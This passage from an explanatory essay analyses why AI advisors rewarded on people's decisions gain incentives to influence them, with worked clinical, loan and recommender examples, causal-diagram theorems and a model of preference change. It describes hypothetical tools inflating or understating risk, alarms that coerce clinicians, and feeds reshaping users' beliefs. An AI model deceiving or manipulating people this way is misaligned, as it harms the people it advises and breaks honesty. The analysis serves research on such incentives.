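# Incentives to influence people when AI advice is rewarded on the decisions they make

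## How advice comes to be rewarded on human decisions

An AI advice system gives a person information or a recommendation before they make a decision. Bank software gives a loan officer a credit score, a hospital system gives a doctor an estimate of a patient's risk, a social media feed puts one post above another, and a chatbot answers a question about which medicine to take. In medicine and criminal justice, leaving the decision to a person is usually deliberate. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) points to regulations and ethical principles that keep people accountable for consequential choices, even where an algorithm performs better alone.

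Developers can train an AI advisor on the accuracy of its advice or on what happens after the person acts. The second option makes sense when accurate advice is only a means to an end, as in medicine, where doctors want patients to recover. But the system's reward then depends on what the person decides, so the system can raise it by changing what the person believes or wants, as well as by giving better advice. The system's influence incentive is the expected reward it can gain by changing a person's beliefs or preferences.

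### From a patient's data to a reward

Take a hospital ward with a tool that estimates each patient's risk of getting seriously worse over the next day. The tool takes in vital signs and laboratory results and displays a probability. The clinician on duty combines that number with what she has seen at the bedside and forms her own view of the danger. She treats now or waits. The patient recovers or does not, and the hospital records which. If the developers train the tool on that record, the whole chain is

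patient data → advice → clinician's belief → clinician's decision → outcome → reward

Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, describe a shorter chain of events that ends at the human's decision. They note that developers currently train decision-aid algorithms to predict accurately, which leaves out everything after the recommendation, and ask what would happen if the goal were to control the final decision.

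The middle of the chain contains three things that everyday speech tends to run together. The clinician's belief is how likely she thinks it is that the patient will get worse. Her preference is how much she minds each kind of mistake. Her choice is what she does. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a study of radiologists, use a simple model in which a doctor acts when

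p / (1 − p) > c_FP / c_FN

Here p is the doctor's belief that the condition is present, and c_FP and c_FN measure how bad a false alarm and a missed case are to her. Suppose the ward clinician thinks that missing a deteriorating patient is four times as bad as treating one who would have been fine. The ratio on the right is then 1/4, and she treats whenever her belief is above 20%. If she came to think a miss was ten times as bad, she would treat whenever her belief was above about 9%.

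A clinician who puts the risk at 15% waits under her original preferences. An adviser could get her to treat either by raising her estimate above 20%, her threshold for treating, or by making her care more about missed cases, which changes her choice without changing her estimate.

### Two ways to train the tool

To train the tool for accuracy, its developers take old patient records in which the outcome is already known and penalize the gap between the tool's estimate and what happened. With a squared penalty, if the true risk is q and the tool displays r, the expected penalty is q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r². That expression is smallest when r equals q. The honest number is the best output the tool can produce, and nothing about the clinician appears anywhere in the calculation. (This works cleanly only on old records. Once clinicians act on the estimates, a correct warning that leads to successful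 treatment looks like a false alarm in the data.)

Training on outcomes usually calls for reinforcement learning, a procedure that tries outputs, records the reward that follows, and shifts the system's policy toward the outputs that led to higher rewards. A reward is a number that the developers' code computes afterward, such as 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not, with something subtracted for needless treatment. A policy is a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does, so an advice policy is the rule by which a system chooses what to tell or show a person who then decides. Stuart Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) describes the aim of reinforcement learning as a policy that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards, where the discount sets how much later rewards count. The optimization horizon is how far ahead the system counts rewards, and a myopic system counts only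 the current step.

On the ward, the reward now depends on the tool's output only through the clinician's decision. This human-mediated reward changes which output is best. Suppose a patient's true risk is 30% and the clinician treats when she believes the risk is above 20%, but long experience of bad software has taught her to halve whatever number she sees. If the tool displays 30%, she believes the risk is 15% and waits when she should have treated. If it displays 45%, she believes the risk is 22.5% and treats. Training on outcomes therefore rewards the tool for displaying 45%, while training on accuracy penalizes it.

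Xu and Dean give a similar example of a loan manager who underweights large probabilities. The algorithm estimates an 80% chance that an applicant will repay. If it reports 0.8, the manager decides as though the chance were 0.67. If it reports 0.94, he decides as though it were 0.8, which matches the algorithm's estimate. Their model favors the algorithm by assuming that it already has the ideal decision and that the manager has no information of his own. Real clinicians often have information of their own, and overriding it would make some decisions worse.

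### Why designers look past accuracy

The main reason to reward AI advice on the decisions people make is that people often use accurate advice poorly. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, measured by agreement with a panel of five specialists. Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' average diagnostic quality, but seeing the AI's predictions did not.

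The radiologists' stated probabilities moved toward the AI's prediction, but they gave it too little weight relative to their own reading, an error that Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect (too much weight is automation bias). They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although both they and the AI were looking at the same X-ray. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, people who only underweight the AI are still better off having it, but counting the shared evidence twice can make the advice harmful. In the data, assistance helped when the AI was confident and hurt when it was uncertain.

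*The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) found that showing oncologists an algorithm's survival estimate changed their prognoses but had little effect on their care decisions. The study asked 51 oncologists to estimate life expectancy for three invented lung cancer patients, and to decide whether to refer them to palliative care and whether to discuss advance care planning. The oncologists then saw a survival estimate from a hypothetical algorithm and answered again. The share of accurate prognoses rose by 20.9 percentage points from a base of 54.9%, while the rates of recommending either kind of care changed by about one point. The gain in accuracy is not surprising, since the researchers built the algorithm's estimates from the same index they used to mark the answers. The survey was also small and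 did not involve real patients, and a doctor's belief can change a lot without crossing the point at which the doctor would act differently.

Xu and Dean list similar disappointing results. Clinicians who chose antidepressants with machine-learning recommendations did no better than clinicians without them, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Risk scores for pretrial detention and sentencing had little overall effect on judges' decisions. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites older research on similar problems with human advisers, in which people discounted suggestions inappropriately and relied too heavily on poor ones.

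AI advice can improve people's decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI assistance did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two did better alone. Where the AI alone did better than people alone, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%, so the advice helped, but people's decisions were still less accurate than the AI's.

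Some of that loss may come from how researchers run these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the 74 papers behind the pooled result and finds that most overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants how their decisions turned out. A clinician who never learns when the tool was right can't tell when to trust it. The studies that did give such feedback had better results, though this finding is tentative.

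Evidence from working hospitals is more encouraging, though thinner. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, found only nine studies that tested an AI tool in live use against ordinary care. Care processes improved fairly consistently; for example, patients with sepsis received antibiotics sooner. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but three of them were not randomized. The reviewers concluded that the benefit seems to depend as much on how alerts reach staff and what staff do about them as on how well the model predicts. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a non-randomized trial of a risk score on general wards, had results consistent with that conclusion. Use of the score was associated with fewer cardiac arrests and deaths, and outcomes were worse where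 staff complied less with the alerts.

Some designers have begun to optimize the whole chain from advice to final decision. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built a system that offers advice only when it is likely to help that user. In a large experiment, the system improved decisions more than constant advice did. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes an adviser that estimates the probability that a person will accept a recommendation, withholds the recommendation when that is better, and measures the loss from the final decision. The estimate of acceptance is a behaviour model, a fitted model that predicts what a person will decide after given advice. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes other systems that use contextual bandits, a one-step relative of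 reinforcement learning, to learn whether to offer support. Perhaps the clearest example of where this leads is in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, where a medical algorithm may recommend a less accurate throat culture over a newer, more precise blood test because the doctor knows how to interpret the culture.

That recommendation is sensible. It is also steering, which means choosing advice for the decision it will produce, whether or not it is the most accurate.

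### The argument, and Russell's early version of it

When a system's reward depends on a person's decision, anything that makes the rewarded decision more likely raises the reward. Better information can do that, and so can a misleading number or a change in what the person wants. Training strengthens whatever raised the reward, and the reward alone does not show which of these led to the decision. A system that learns well enough may therefore learn to influence people in ways they would object to, even if no developer intended it.

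Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made an early version of this argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). His example was software that picks items for a social media feed to maximize clicks. It can show people what they already like, but Russell argued that it can get more clicks by changing users so that their clicks become more predictable, and that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), made a related case with Olaf Groth in *WIRED* that August. According to CHAI's *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019), they blamed adaptive news feeds and bots for a rise in political radicalism and proposed something like clinical trials for such algorithms.

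In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell writes that feed algorithms "will" learn to manipulate people into clicking more predictably, citing the *WIRED* article as support. In *If We Succeed*, he writes more cautiously of a possibility that machines gradually mold people's preferences in ways that make them easier to satisfy.

An incentive can exist without any system acting on it. It is present if the behaviour would raise reward, revealed if the learner could discover that from its training, and pursued if the learner does it. Russell's reasoning is a good argument that the incentive to reshape users is present, but much weaker evidence that the feeds of 2019 were pursuing it. Reshaping a user might gain few clicks compared with showing her what she already likes, and noise could hide those gains from the learner. A myopic system, which counts only the next click,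 gains nothing from changing what she will want next month. Some of what a feed does also has a more innocent explanation. If it introduces someone to a channel she had never heard of and she watches fifty of its videos, her clicks have become easier to predict, but she may simply have learned that the channel exists.

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) prove in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that an incentive to control something can arise only where a causal path runs from the system's decision through that thing to its reward. On the ward, such a path runs through the clinician's belief. Whether learning systems act on such an incentive is an empirical question, which researchers have studied in simulated recommender systems and other settings.

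### Influence, deception and manipulation

Influence is not a problem in itself, because advice that never changed a decision would be worthless. When a clinician treats a patient because the tool displayed its honest estimate of 30%, the tool has influenced the decision as intended.

Deception is narrower because it works by giving the person a false belief. The inflated 45% is deceptive even though the patient benefits. Manipulation changes a decision by getting around the person's judgment, and it doesn't require a falsehood. For example, a tool could display the correct 30% and sound an alarm every two minutes until the clinician treats the patient to make it stop. Some steering is neither deceptive nor manipulative. Recommending the throat culture deceives nobody, provided the algorithm does not present the culture as the more accurate test, and Noti and Chen's system influences people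 partly by giving no advice in some cases.

An outcome reward gives the same score to the honest 30% with a clear explanation, the inflated 45% and the relentless alarm whenever each persuades the clinician to treat the patient. Which kind of influence the reward favours depends partly on what works most reliably on this clinician and partly on what the reward measures. If it measures recovery, a false number raises the reward only when the clinician would otherwise have chosen badly. If it measures her satisfaction with the tool, or the number of procedures the hospital bills, a false number can raise the reward even when she would have decided well without it.

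## What causal diagrams prove about the incentive

Carey and colleagues' condition, that a causal path must run from the system's decision through a variable to its reward, comes from a theory built on causal influence diagrams, which are drawings of a decision problem in which arrows stand for causes. Decision analysts used influence diagrams to help people choose well. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead used them to predict what a machine learning system will do if its training succeeds in maximizing a given objective.

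### Drawing the ward

A diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node stands for what the system chooses, a utility node for a quantity its training maximizes, and a structure node for anything else that matters. An arrow from one node to another means the first can directly affect the second, and an arrow into the decision node means the system sees the value of the node it comes from before choosing. The arrows never form a loop, and none leave a utility node.

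For the hospital tool, the decision node D is the number on the screen. The patient's condition C affects the records R, which the tool reads, so arrows run C → R → D. The clinician's belief B depends on the number and on what she saw at the bedside, so arrows run into it from both D and C. Her belief determines her choice T, which is to treat or wait. Suppose the developers reward the tool when she treats a patient who would otherwise have got worse, or waits with one who would not. The utility node U then has arrows from T and C. Everything that the tool's choice affects lies on one line:

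D → B → T → U

The diagram shows which things can affect which, but not by how much. Calculating anything also requires a function for every node except D, giving that node's value from the nodes pointing into it, and a probability distribution over background factors that the diagram omits. Everitt and colleagues call the diagram, functions and distribution together a structural causal influence model. The missing function at D is the advice policy, and an optimal policy is any that achieves the highest expected utility. Many models share one diagram. For example, the same arrows fit a clinician who trusts the screen and one who ignores it, because an arrow permits an effect without guaranteeing one.

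### From value of control to the instrumental control incentive

An older idea in decision analysis is the value of control. It asks whether the decision-maker would do better if a wizard let it set some variable X however it liked. In symbols, X has positive value of control if

max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U_g]

where π is a policy, g is a new rule for X, and U_g is the utility when X follows that rule. On the ward, the patient's condition has value of control, since a tool that could make every patient healthy would never see a wrong decision. The tool has no such power, of course. Carey and colleagues object that incentives defined this way overstate what shapes behaviour: a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even with no way of bringing that about.

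An instrumental control incentive can exist only on variables that the system can influence. The test for one on the clinician's belief starts with an optimal policy and a particular patient.

1. Let the tool display what the optimal policy displays, and work out the expected reward.
2. Pick some other report d, and work out what the clinician would have believed had she seen d. Call that belief B_d.
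3. Give her the belief B_d but leave everything else as it was, including the number on the screen, except where her changed belief changes it. Work out the expected reward again, and call the utility in this case U_{B_d}.

U_{B_d} is a nested counterfactual, because one hypothetical (the belief she would have had) sits inside another (the reward if she had held it). There is an instrumental control incentive on B if, for every optimal policy, there is a situation s that can actually arise and an alternative report d such that

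E[U_{B_d} | s] ≠ E[U | s]

The 2021 definition does not specify whether it means some d or every d. Carey and colleagues' earlier version uses "some", as does the later proof. In words, the test is whether the tool's choice of report would matter if it could choose purely for the effect on her belief.

On the ward, the report affects the reward only through the clinician's belief, so step 3 adds nothing to step 2. Step 3 matters when there is also a direct route to the reward. A post in a social media feed affects clicks directly, by being interesting or dull, and it may also change the reader's opinions. The nested counterfactual counts clicks on the post the feed actually showed, by a reader whose opinions were shaped by a different post, which isolates the effect through opinion. The definition also excludes side effects. If every optimal policy tired the clinician but her tiredness did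 not affect the reward, there would be no incentive on tiredness.

### The theorem

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path (a chain of arrows all pointing forward) runs from the decision through X to a utility node.

There is no incentive without a path from D through X to a utility node. If the path is missing, either no chain of arrows leads from D to X, or none leads from X to any utility node. In the first case, a different decision leaves X as it was, so X_d equals X and replacing X with X_d changes nothing. In the second, X may change, but the reward does not depend on it. In both cases U_{X_d} equals U for every policy and any functions and probabilities attached to the diagram. A designer who has the arrows right can therefore rule out the incentive without measuring anything.

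The proof in the other direction constructs a model for any diagram that has the path. The decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The reward then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1, which earns 1. Had X taken the value that follows from choosing 0, the reward would have been 0 instead, so this model has the incentive. One artificial model is enough because "admits" means only that some model with this diagram has the incentive.

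The paper's main example is a feed that picks posts to maximize clicks. Its diagram contains the user's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, the posts, the user's opinions after reading them, and the clicks. Every node except the decision has potential value of control. Only the clicks and the influenced opinions lie on a path from the posts to the reward, and the original opinions drop out because no post can change what the user thought beforehand. So the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions. Like Russell, Everitt and colleagues suggest that a feed could gain by making clicks easier to predict, in their example with posts that provoke strong emotion. That is a guess about users, and the theorem leaves it open. (Rewarding the feed on predicted clicks, based on the original opinions, takes influenced opinions off the path.)

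### One diagram, two rewards

An invented example shows how much the diagram leaves undecided. The clinician treats if she puts the probability that the patient will get worse at 0.5 or higher. Without advice, she puts it at 0.4. When she sees a report r, she moves three quarters of the way toward it, to 0.4 + 0.75(r − 0.4). In this example, the tool knows the true risk and the clinician has no information that it lacks.

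The first case is a tool rewarded for right decisions, advising a patient whose true risk is 0.8. An honest report moves her belief to 0.7, so she treats and is right with probability 0.8. With a blank screen, her belief would have stayed at 0.4, and she would have waited and been right with probability 0.2. Taking d to be the blank screen, E[U] is 0.8 and E[U_{B_d}] is 0.2. Every optimal policy must get this patient treated, so the gap exists for all of them, and the tool has an instrumental control incentive on her belief. This incentive is not objectionable, because the gap of 0.6 is the value of the advice.

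Now suppose the developers pay the tool 1 for every treatment and 0 otherwise, and a patient arrives whose true risk is 0.3.

| True risk | Report | Her belief | Her choice | Expected reward for right decisions | Reward for treatments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 (honest) | 0.70 | treats | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 (honest) | 0.325 | waits | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 (inflated) | 0.70 | treats | 0.3 | 1 |

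If the tool is rewarded whenever the patient is treated, the inflated report earns 1 and the honest report earns 0. If it is rewarded for right decisions, the inflated report earns 0.3 and the honest one 0.7. The same diagram covers both rewards, since the arrow from C to U can have no effect, as it does when the reward depends only on treatment. The theorem gives the same incentive on the same node in both cases, even though the false report is worth more than the true one for this patient only when treatment is rewarded.

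A system can also have an instrumental control incentive when it gains nothing by influencing someone. When the tool is rewarded for right decisions and the patient is at 0.3, the clinician would have waited anyway, so a blank screen earns the same 0.7 as the honest report. The definition is still satisfied, because a report of 0.8 would have cut the reward to 0.3. It requires a difference in reward in either direction, so influence that lowers the reward counts as much as influence that raises it.

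### Does any such policy gain the incentive?

The theorem does not prove that every advice policy trained on human decisions gains an incentive to influence people, because a model can have no such incentive even when its diagram contains a path from the report to the reward. For example, if the clinician moves her belief only a tenth of the way toward each report, even a report of 1 leaves it at 0.46. She then waits whatever the screen shows, so the choice of report does not affect the reward.

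Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, an earlier paper on the value-of-control version, that their graphical definitions can overestimate incentives. They cite Christopher Meek's proof, for a related property of causal graphs, that almost all probability distributions have the dependence that the graph permits. They write that this result "could likely be adapted" to incentives, which is a reasonable conjecture, though they offer no proof. Even if they are right, the adapted result would only tell us that an incentive permitted by the graph is almost never exactly zero. If the stubborn clinician had a one-in-a-million chance of being swayed, she would still count as a case with the incentive. The 2021 paper states that its results do not help with comparing the relative strength of different incentives.

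So a weaker version of the claim holds. Nearly any system whose advice affects its reward through someone's belief has some instrumental control incentive on that belief, though it may be tiny. This includes every useful adviser, since a clinician might as well switch off a tool whose reports could not change the reward by changing what she believes. Honest and false advice can both affect the reward this way, so a test that checks only for this path cannot distinguish them.

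Other researchers draw the line by how the influence works. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), on AI agents that steer one another, distinguishes persuasion, which supplies information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its reasoning, from deception, which supplies false premises, and from coercion, which threatens or imposes unpleasant consequences. A careful causal diagram of the ward could separate coercion from the other two. The alarm that sounds every two minutes works by making waiting unpleasant, so its influence would run through a separate node for that unpleasantness. Persuasion and deception would still both act through the node for belief, and adding more arrows around that node would not separate them.

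### When the drawing is wrong

The no-path half of the theorem is only as reliable as the diagram. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* gives two diagrams that yield identical probabilities under every policy, although one omits an arrow that exists. Only the complete diagram shows the incentive, and observing the results of each policy would never expose the mistake. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, likewise report a result that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model. Designers have an advantage over most people who need causal knowledge, because they choose the objective and so know many of the arrows that lead to it.

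A causal diagram of training for accuracy can easily omit an arrow. When a model is trained on old records, the diagram has no path through anyone's beliefs. Training on live patients adds one if the clinician's response to the prediction changes the outcome used to score it. The 2019 paper makes this point about question-answering systems rewarded for being right. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and make the prediction come true.

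The effect can be more harmful in a hospital. Suppose a patient's risk of getting worse is 0.8 without treatment and 0.1 with it, and the tool's penalty is the squared difference between the risk it reports and the outcome (1 if the patient gets worse, 0 if not). If the tool honestly reports 0.8, the clinician treats the patient, who usually recovers, and the expected penalty is 0.58. If it reports 0.53, the clinician's belief stays just under 0.5, so she waits. The patient probably gets worse, but the expected penalty is only 0.23, lower than for any report that leads to treatment. The tool therefore has an incentive to understate the risk, even though it isn't rewarded for treatments or any other decisions.

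Carey and colleagues also warn that showing a system has no incentive to influence X means little in practice if another variable stands in for X. A feed might have no incentive to influence users' opinions but have one to influence their mood, and the posts that produce a profitable mood could be the same ones that shift their opinions. The feed could then change users' opinions even though the diagram correctly shows no incentive to do so.

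The theory also assumes that the system finds an optimal policy. The 2019 paper calls this assumption almost always unrealistic, but defends it as the limit that systems approach as they become more intelligent. The diagram can help determine whether an incentive is present, but not whether the learner could discover it or acts on it.

### When misleading pays

Since the path cannot separate good advice from bad, the conditions for misleading must come from the functions attached to it.

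One is a reward that departs from the person's own aim. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, isolate this in a small game. A sender sees a number that is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and sends a signal to a receiver who wants to bet on the right number. The sender earns something when the receiver bets correctly, but in a random tenth of rounds it earns more if the receiver bets on the next number up. The sender does best by lying in the random tenth and reporting truthfully in the rest, so the difference in reward does not make every report false. On the ward, payment by treatment and honest advice both favour treating the patient at 0.8, and they conflict only where an honestly informed clinician would wait.

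A reward that matches the person's aim can still favor exaggeration if the person distorts honest advice, as the clinician who halved every number did. The clinician in the table discounts advice less, but enough to change some decisions. Suppose a patient's true risk is 0.52. An honest report moves the clinician's estimate to 0.49, so she waits and is right with probability 0.48. A report of 0.54 moves her estimate to 0.505, so she treats and is right with probability 0.52. The tool gains 0.04 by exaggerating, although the same reward penalized exaggeration for the patient at 0.3. This happens only for true risks from 0.5 to about 0.53, where the clinician's discounting of an honest report changes her decision.

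A reward that matches the aim of right decisions also gives the tool no incentive to report the accurate number when an exaggerated one would lead to the same decision. For the patient at 0.8, a report of 0.95 leads to the same treatment and earns the same reward as a report of 0.8.

The system also needs a usable channel, meaning it can send a false report that the person will believe. If the tool rewarded for treatment shows 0.8 for every patient, a clinician who follows up her patients will notice that most of them would have been fine, and she will stop reading the screen. Her belief then stays at 0.4 whatever the tool shows, so the tool gains nothing by lying. Deception lasts longest when it is rare. In the signalling game, a receiver that always follows the signal is right in 90% of rounds, compared with a third if it guesses, so it does better to keep trusting a sender known to lie.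 Sahbane and colleagues held the receiver's policy fixed when they trained the sender, so their experiments do not cover a receiver that learns from being fooled.

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey, makes the broader claim that deception occurs only when an incentive, a capability and a trigger in the context are all present. The survey bases this scheme on an analogy with the "fraud triangle", which criminologists use to explain fraud at work. The scheme is a way of organizing cases, and no theorem supports it, but it is consistent with the arithmetic here, which shows that an incentive alone is not enough.

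### Definitions of intention and deception

Since 2021, researchers have tried to extend the theory to cover the distinctions that the path test misses. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes how they have used this family of causal models to define when an AI system is honest, deceptive or manipulative. Most of these definitions rely on a notion of intention.

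Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, start from a simple test. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good had it guaranteed that outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would not have lit the fire if he were getting the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still have lit it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car. The full definition also covers actions taken for several reasons and outcomes that occur only in some circumstances.

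Ward and colleagues then prove that intention has the same graphical test as the instrumental control incentive. An agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a directed path from its decision to its utility, and any diagram with such a path has some model in which the agent does intend it. The diagram alone therefore can't distinguish the two concepts. They can differ once the model's probabilities and utilities are specified, because the instrumental control incentive is a property of all optimal policies, while intention concerns the reasons for the policy that the agent actually follows.

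In their recommender example, a user prefers either comedy or drama, and watches anything that matches the preference or is addictive. The system earns a reward of 1 if the user watches. Two policies are optimal, one that matches the user's taste and one that always shows addictive content, so which one training produces depends on something other than the reward, such as which the learner happens to find first. If the user were immune to addictive content, only the matching policy would be optimal.

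Sahbane and colleagues use a similar notion of intention in their definition of deception. A system deceives a person about a proposition if it intentionally causes the person's decision, the person falsely believes the proposition, and the system does not believe it. A person or system believes a proposition if they act as though they had observed it to be true, and would have acted differently had they observed it to be false.

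This does separate the two clinician cases. Let the proposition be that the patient's risk is at least 0.5. With the patient at 0.8, the tool intentionally causes the treatment, but the clinician's belief is true, so there is no deception. With the patient at 0.3 and payment by treatment, she acts on a false belief that the tool does not share, and all three conditions hold. The verdict can depend on the proposition, though. The clinician who halves every number needs to see 45% before she will treat a patient at 30%. She is right that the risk exceeds her 20% threshold, so she is not deceived about that, but she is deceived about the tool's own estimate, because she would have waited had she known it was 30%. Whether that kind of deception is acceptable depends on what clinicians are owed, which a causal diagram cannot settle.

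Ward and colleagues also define intention in a way that an outsider can test without knowing the system's reward. The test is to guarantee an outcome and see whether the system's behaviour changes. When a user told GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it advised the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get help sent. One could run the same test on the ward by telling the tool that the clinician has already decided to treat. If the tool then drops from an inflated 0.8 to its honest estimate of 0.3, it had inflated the number to get the treatment. A tool that kept showing 0.8 would be harder to judge, because the equivalence that Ward and colleagues prove between behaviour and intention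 assumes a system that prefers one policy to another only when it strictly gains by it.

The test can also give the wrong result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably made the request look more dangerous, but a naive reading of the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make a bomb. Telling a language model that an outcome is settled also gives it information about the user, so changing the prompt rarely changes only one thing.

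## What long-horizon models prove about changing preferences

Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers a single decision, but most advice systems meet the same person many times. A feed may show one reader hundreds of posts a week, and a hospital ward tool may advise the same clinicians for years. If early advice changes what someone wants, it changes how she responds to all later advice. A system that maximizes total reward over many steps can therefore gain by changing her preferences early, even if that lowers its reward at first.

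Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled this situation in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Russell, one of the five authors, raised a worry about social media feeds in his 2019 book, and the model makes that worry precise.

### A reward function for each state of mind

The standard model of repeated decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores each step. The aim is a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards over an optimization horizon of H steps. The reward function never changes, so using it to represent what a person wants means assuming that what she wants doesn't change either.

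Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the outside world, A is the set of actions the system can take, and Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how she judges the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, so an action can change the person as well as the world. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which scores every possible step, including steps that happen while she is in a different cognitive state.

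That last feature matters most because it lets a DR-MDP represent what a person thinks today of something that will happen after she has changed. A modeller could add her state of mind to the state of an ordinary MDP, but the natural reading would then be that she scores each step as she is at that step. In a DR-MDP, someone must still decide which of her scores count. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has made that choice, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP again. Standard methods can then solve it, though they don't determine which scores should count.

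### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can either show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob scores the two actions differently in each state:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
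| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob objects to the conspiracy theories even for times when he would have come to like them, while influenced Bob wants them even for times when he would have lost interest.

Suppose the system's reward at each step is the score Bob gives at that step. The total is the real-time reward:

U_RT = Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks come close to maximizing total reward as the user judges it at each moment, because each click reflects her preferences at the time. In their example, Bob starts in his natural state, so the first conspiracy theory he is shown earns −100 and each later one earns 100.

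| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

No mixture of the two actions beats the better column at any of these horizons. In general, always influencing earns 100H − 200 and doing nothing earns 10H, so influence wins from a horizon of three, and its lead then grows by 90 with every extra step. (An appendix table in the paper lists this example as one where influence is optimal at every horizon, but both the main text and the arithmetic put the start at three.)

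The best policy by natural Bob's reward function is to do nothing forever, and the best by influenced Bob's is to show him conspiracy theories forever. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when, as here, no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

Most readers will side with natural Bob. The paper's second example uses the same numbers for a different situation. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energized, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. In this case, it is much less obvious that the earlier self's preferences should decide. But any rule based only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so it can't leave Bob alone and also nudge Diana.

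One could object that the model leaves out the facts that distinguish them, such as whether Diana wants to become someone who exercises. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the model's reward functions score the system's actions and cannot directly score a move from one state of mind to another. They reply that designers will rarely be able to elicit everything relevant from people and put it in the reward. That is a good reply for a general chatbot or a social media feed, but a weaker one for a fitness coach, whose designers can write down the change they intend and ask users whether they want it.

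### The incentive and the theorem

To say that a system influenced someone, one has to say what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare the system with a do-nothing policy, π_noop, that takes a no-operation action at every step. The person's cognitive state may change under that policy too, and they call the probabilities of the different paths it could take the natural reward evolution. An objective creates a reward-influence incentive if every optimal policy π* changes those probabilities:

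P(θ_0, …, θ_H−1 | π*) ≠ P(θ_0, …, θ_H−1 | π_noop)

With the real-time reward, Bob's case has no incentive for influence at horizons of one and two, because the only optimal policy is to do nothing. The incentive appears at a horizon of three.

Theorem 1 in the paper shows that this is part of a more general pattern. It assumes that

- the model is finite and the person has only two cognitive states;
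- change is deterministic, and happens only if the system takes a particular influence action in a state that it can reach;
- once changed, the person never changes back.

Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless run. The theorem says that if, for some policy and some ε > 0,

r̄(after the change) − max r̄(without ever changing her) > ε

then at every long enough horizon there is a reward-influence incentive.

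The proof constructs a policy that takes the shortest route to the influence action and then follows the higher-reward policy. Reaching that action takes a fixed number of steps, so the reward lost on the way, however large, is fixed. The gain afterward grows with the horizon, so over a long enough horizon it always makes up for the loss.

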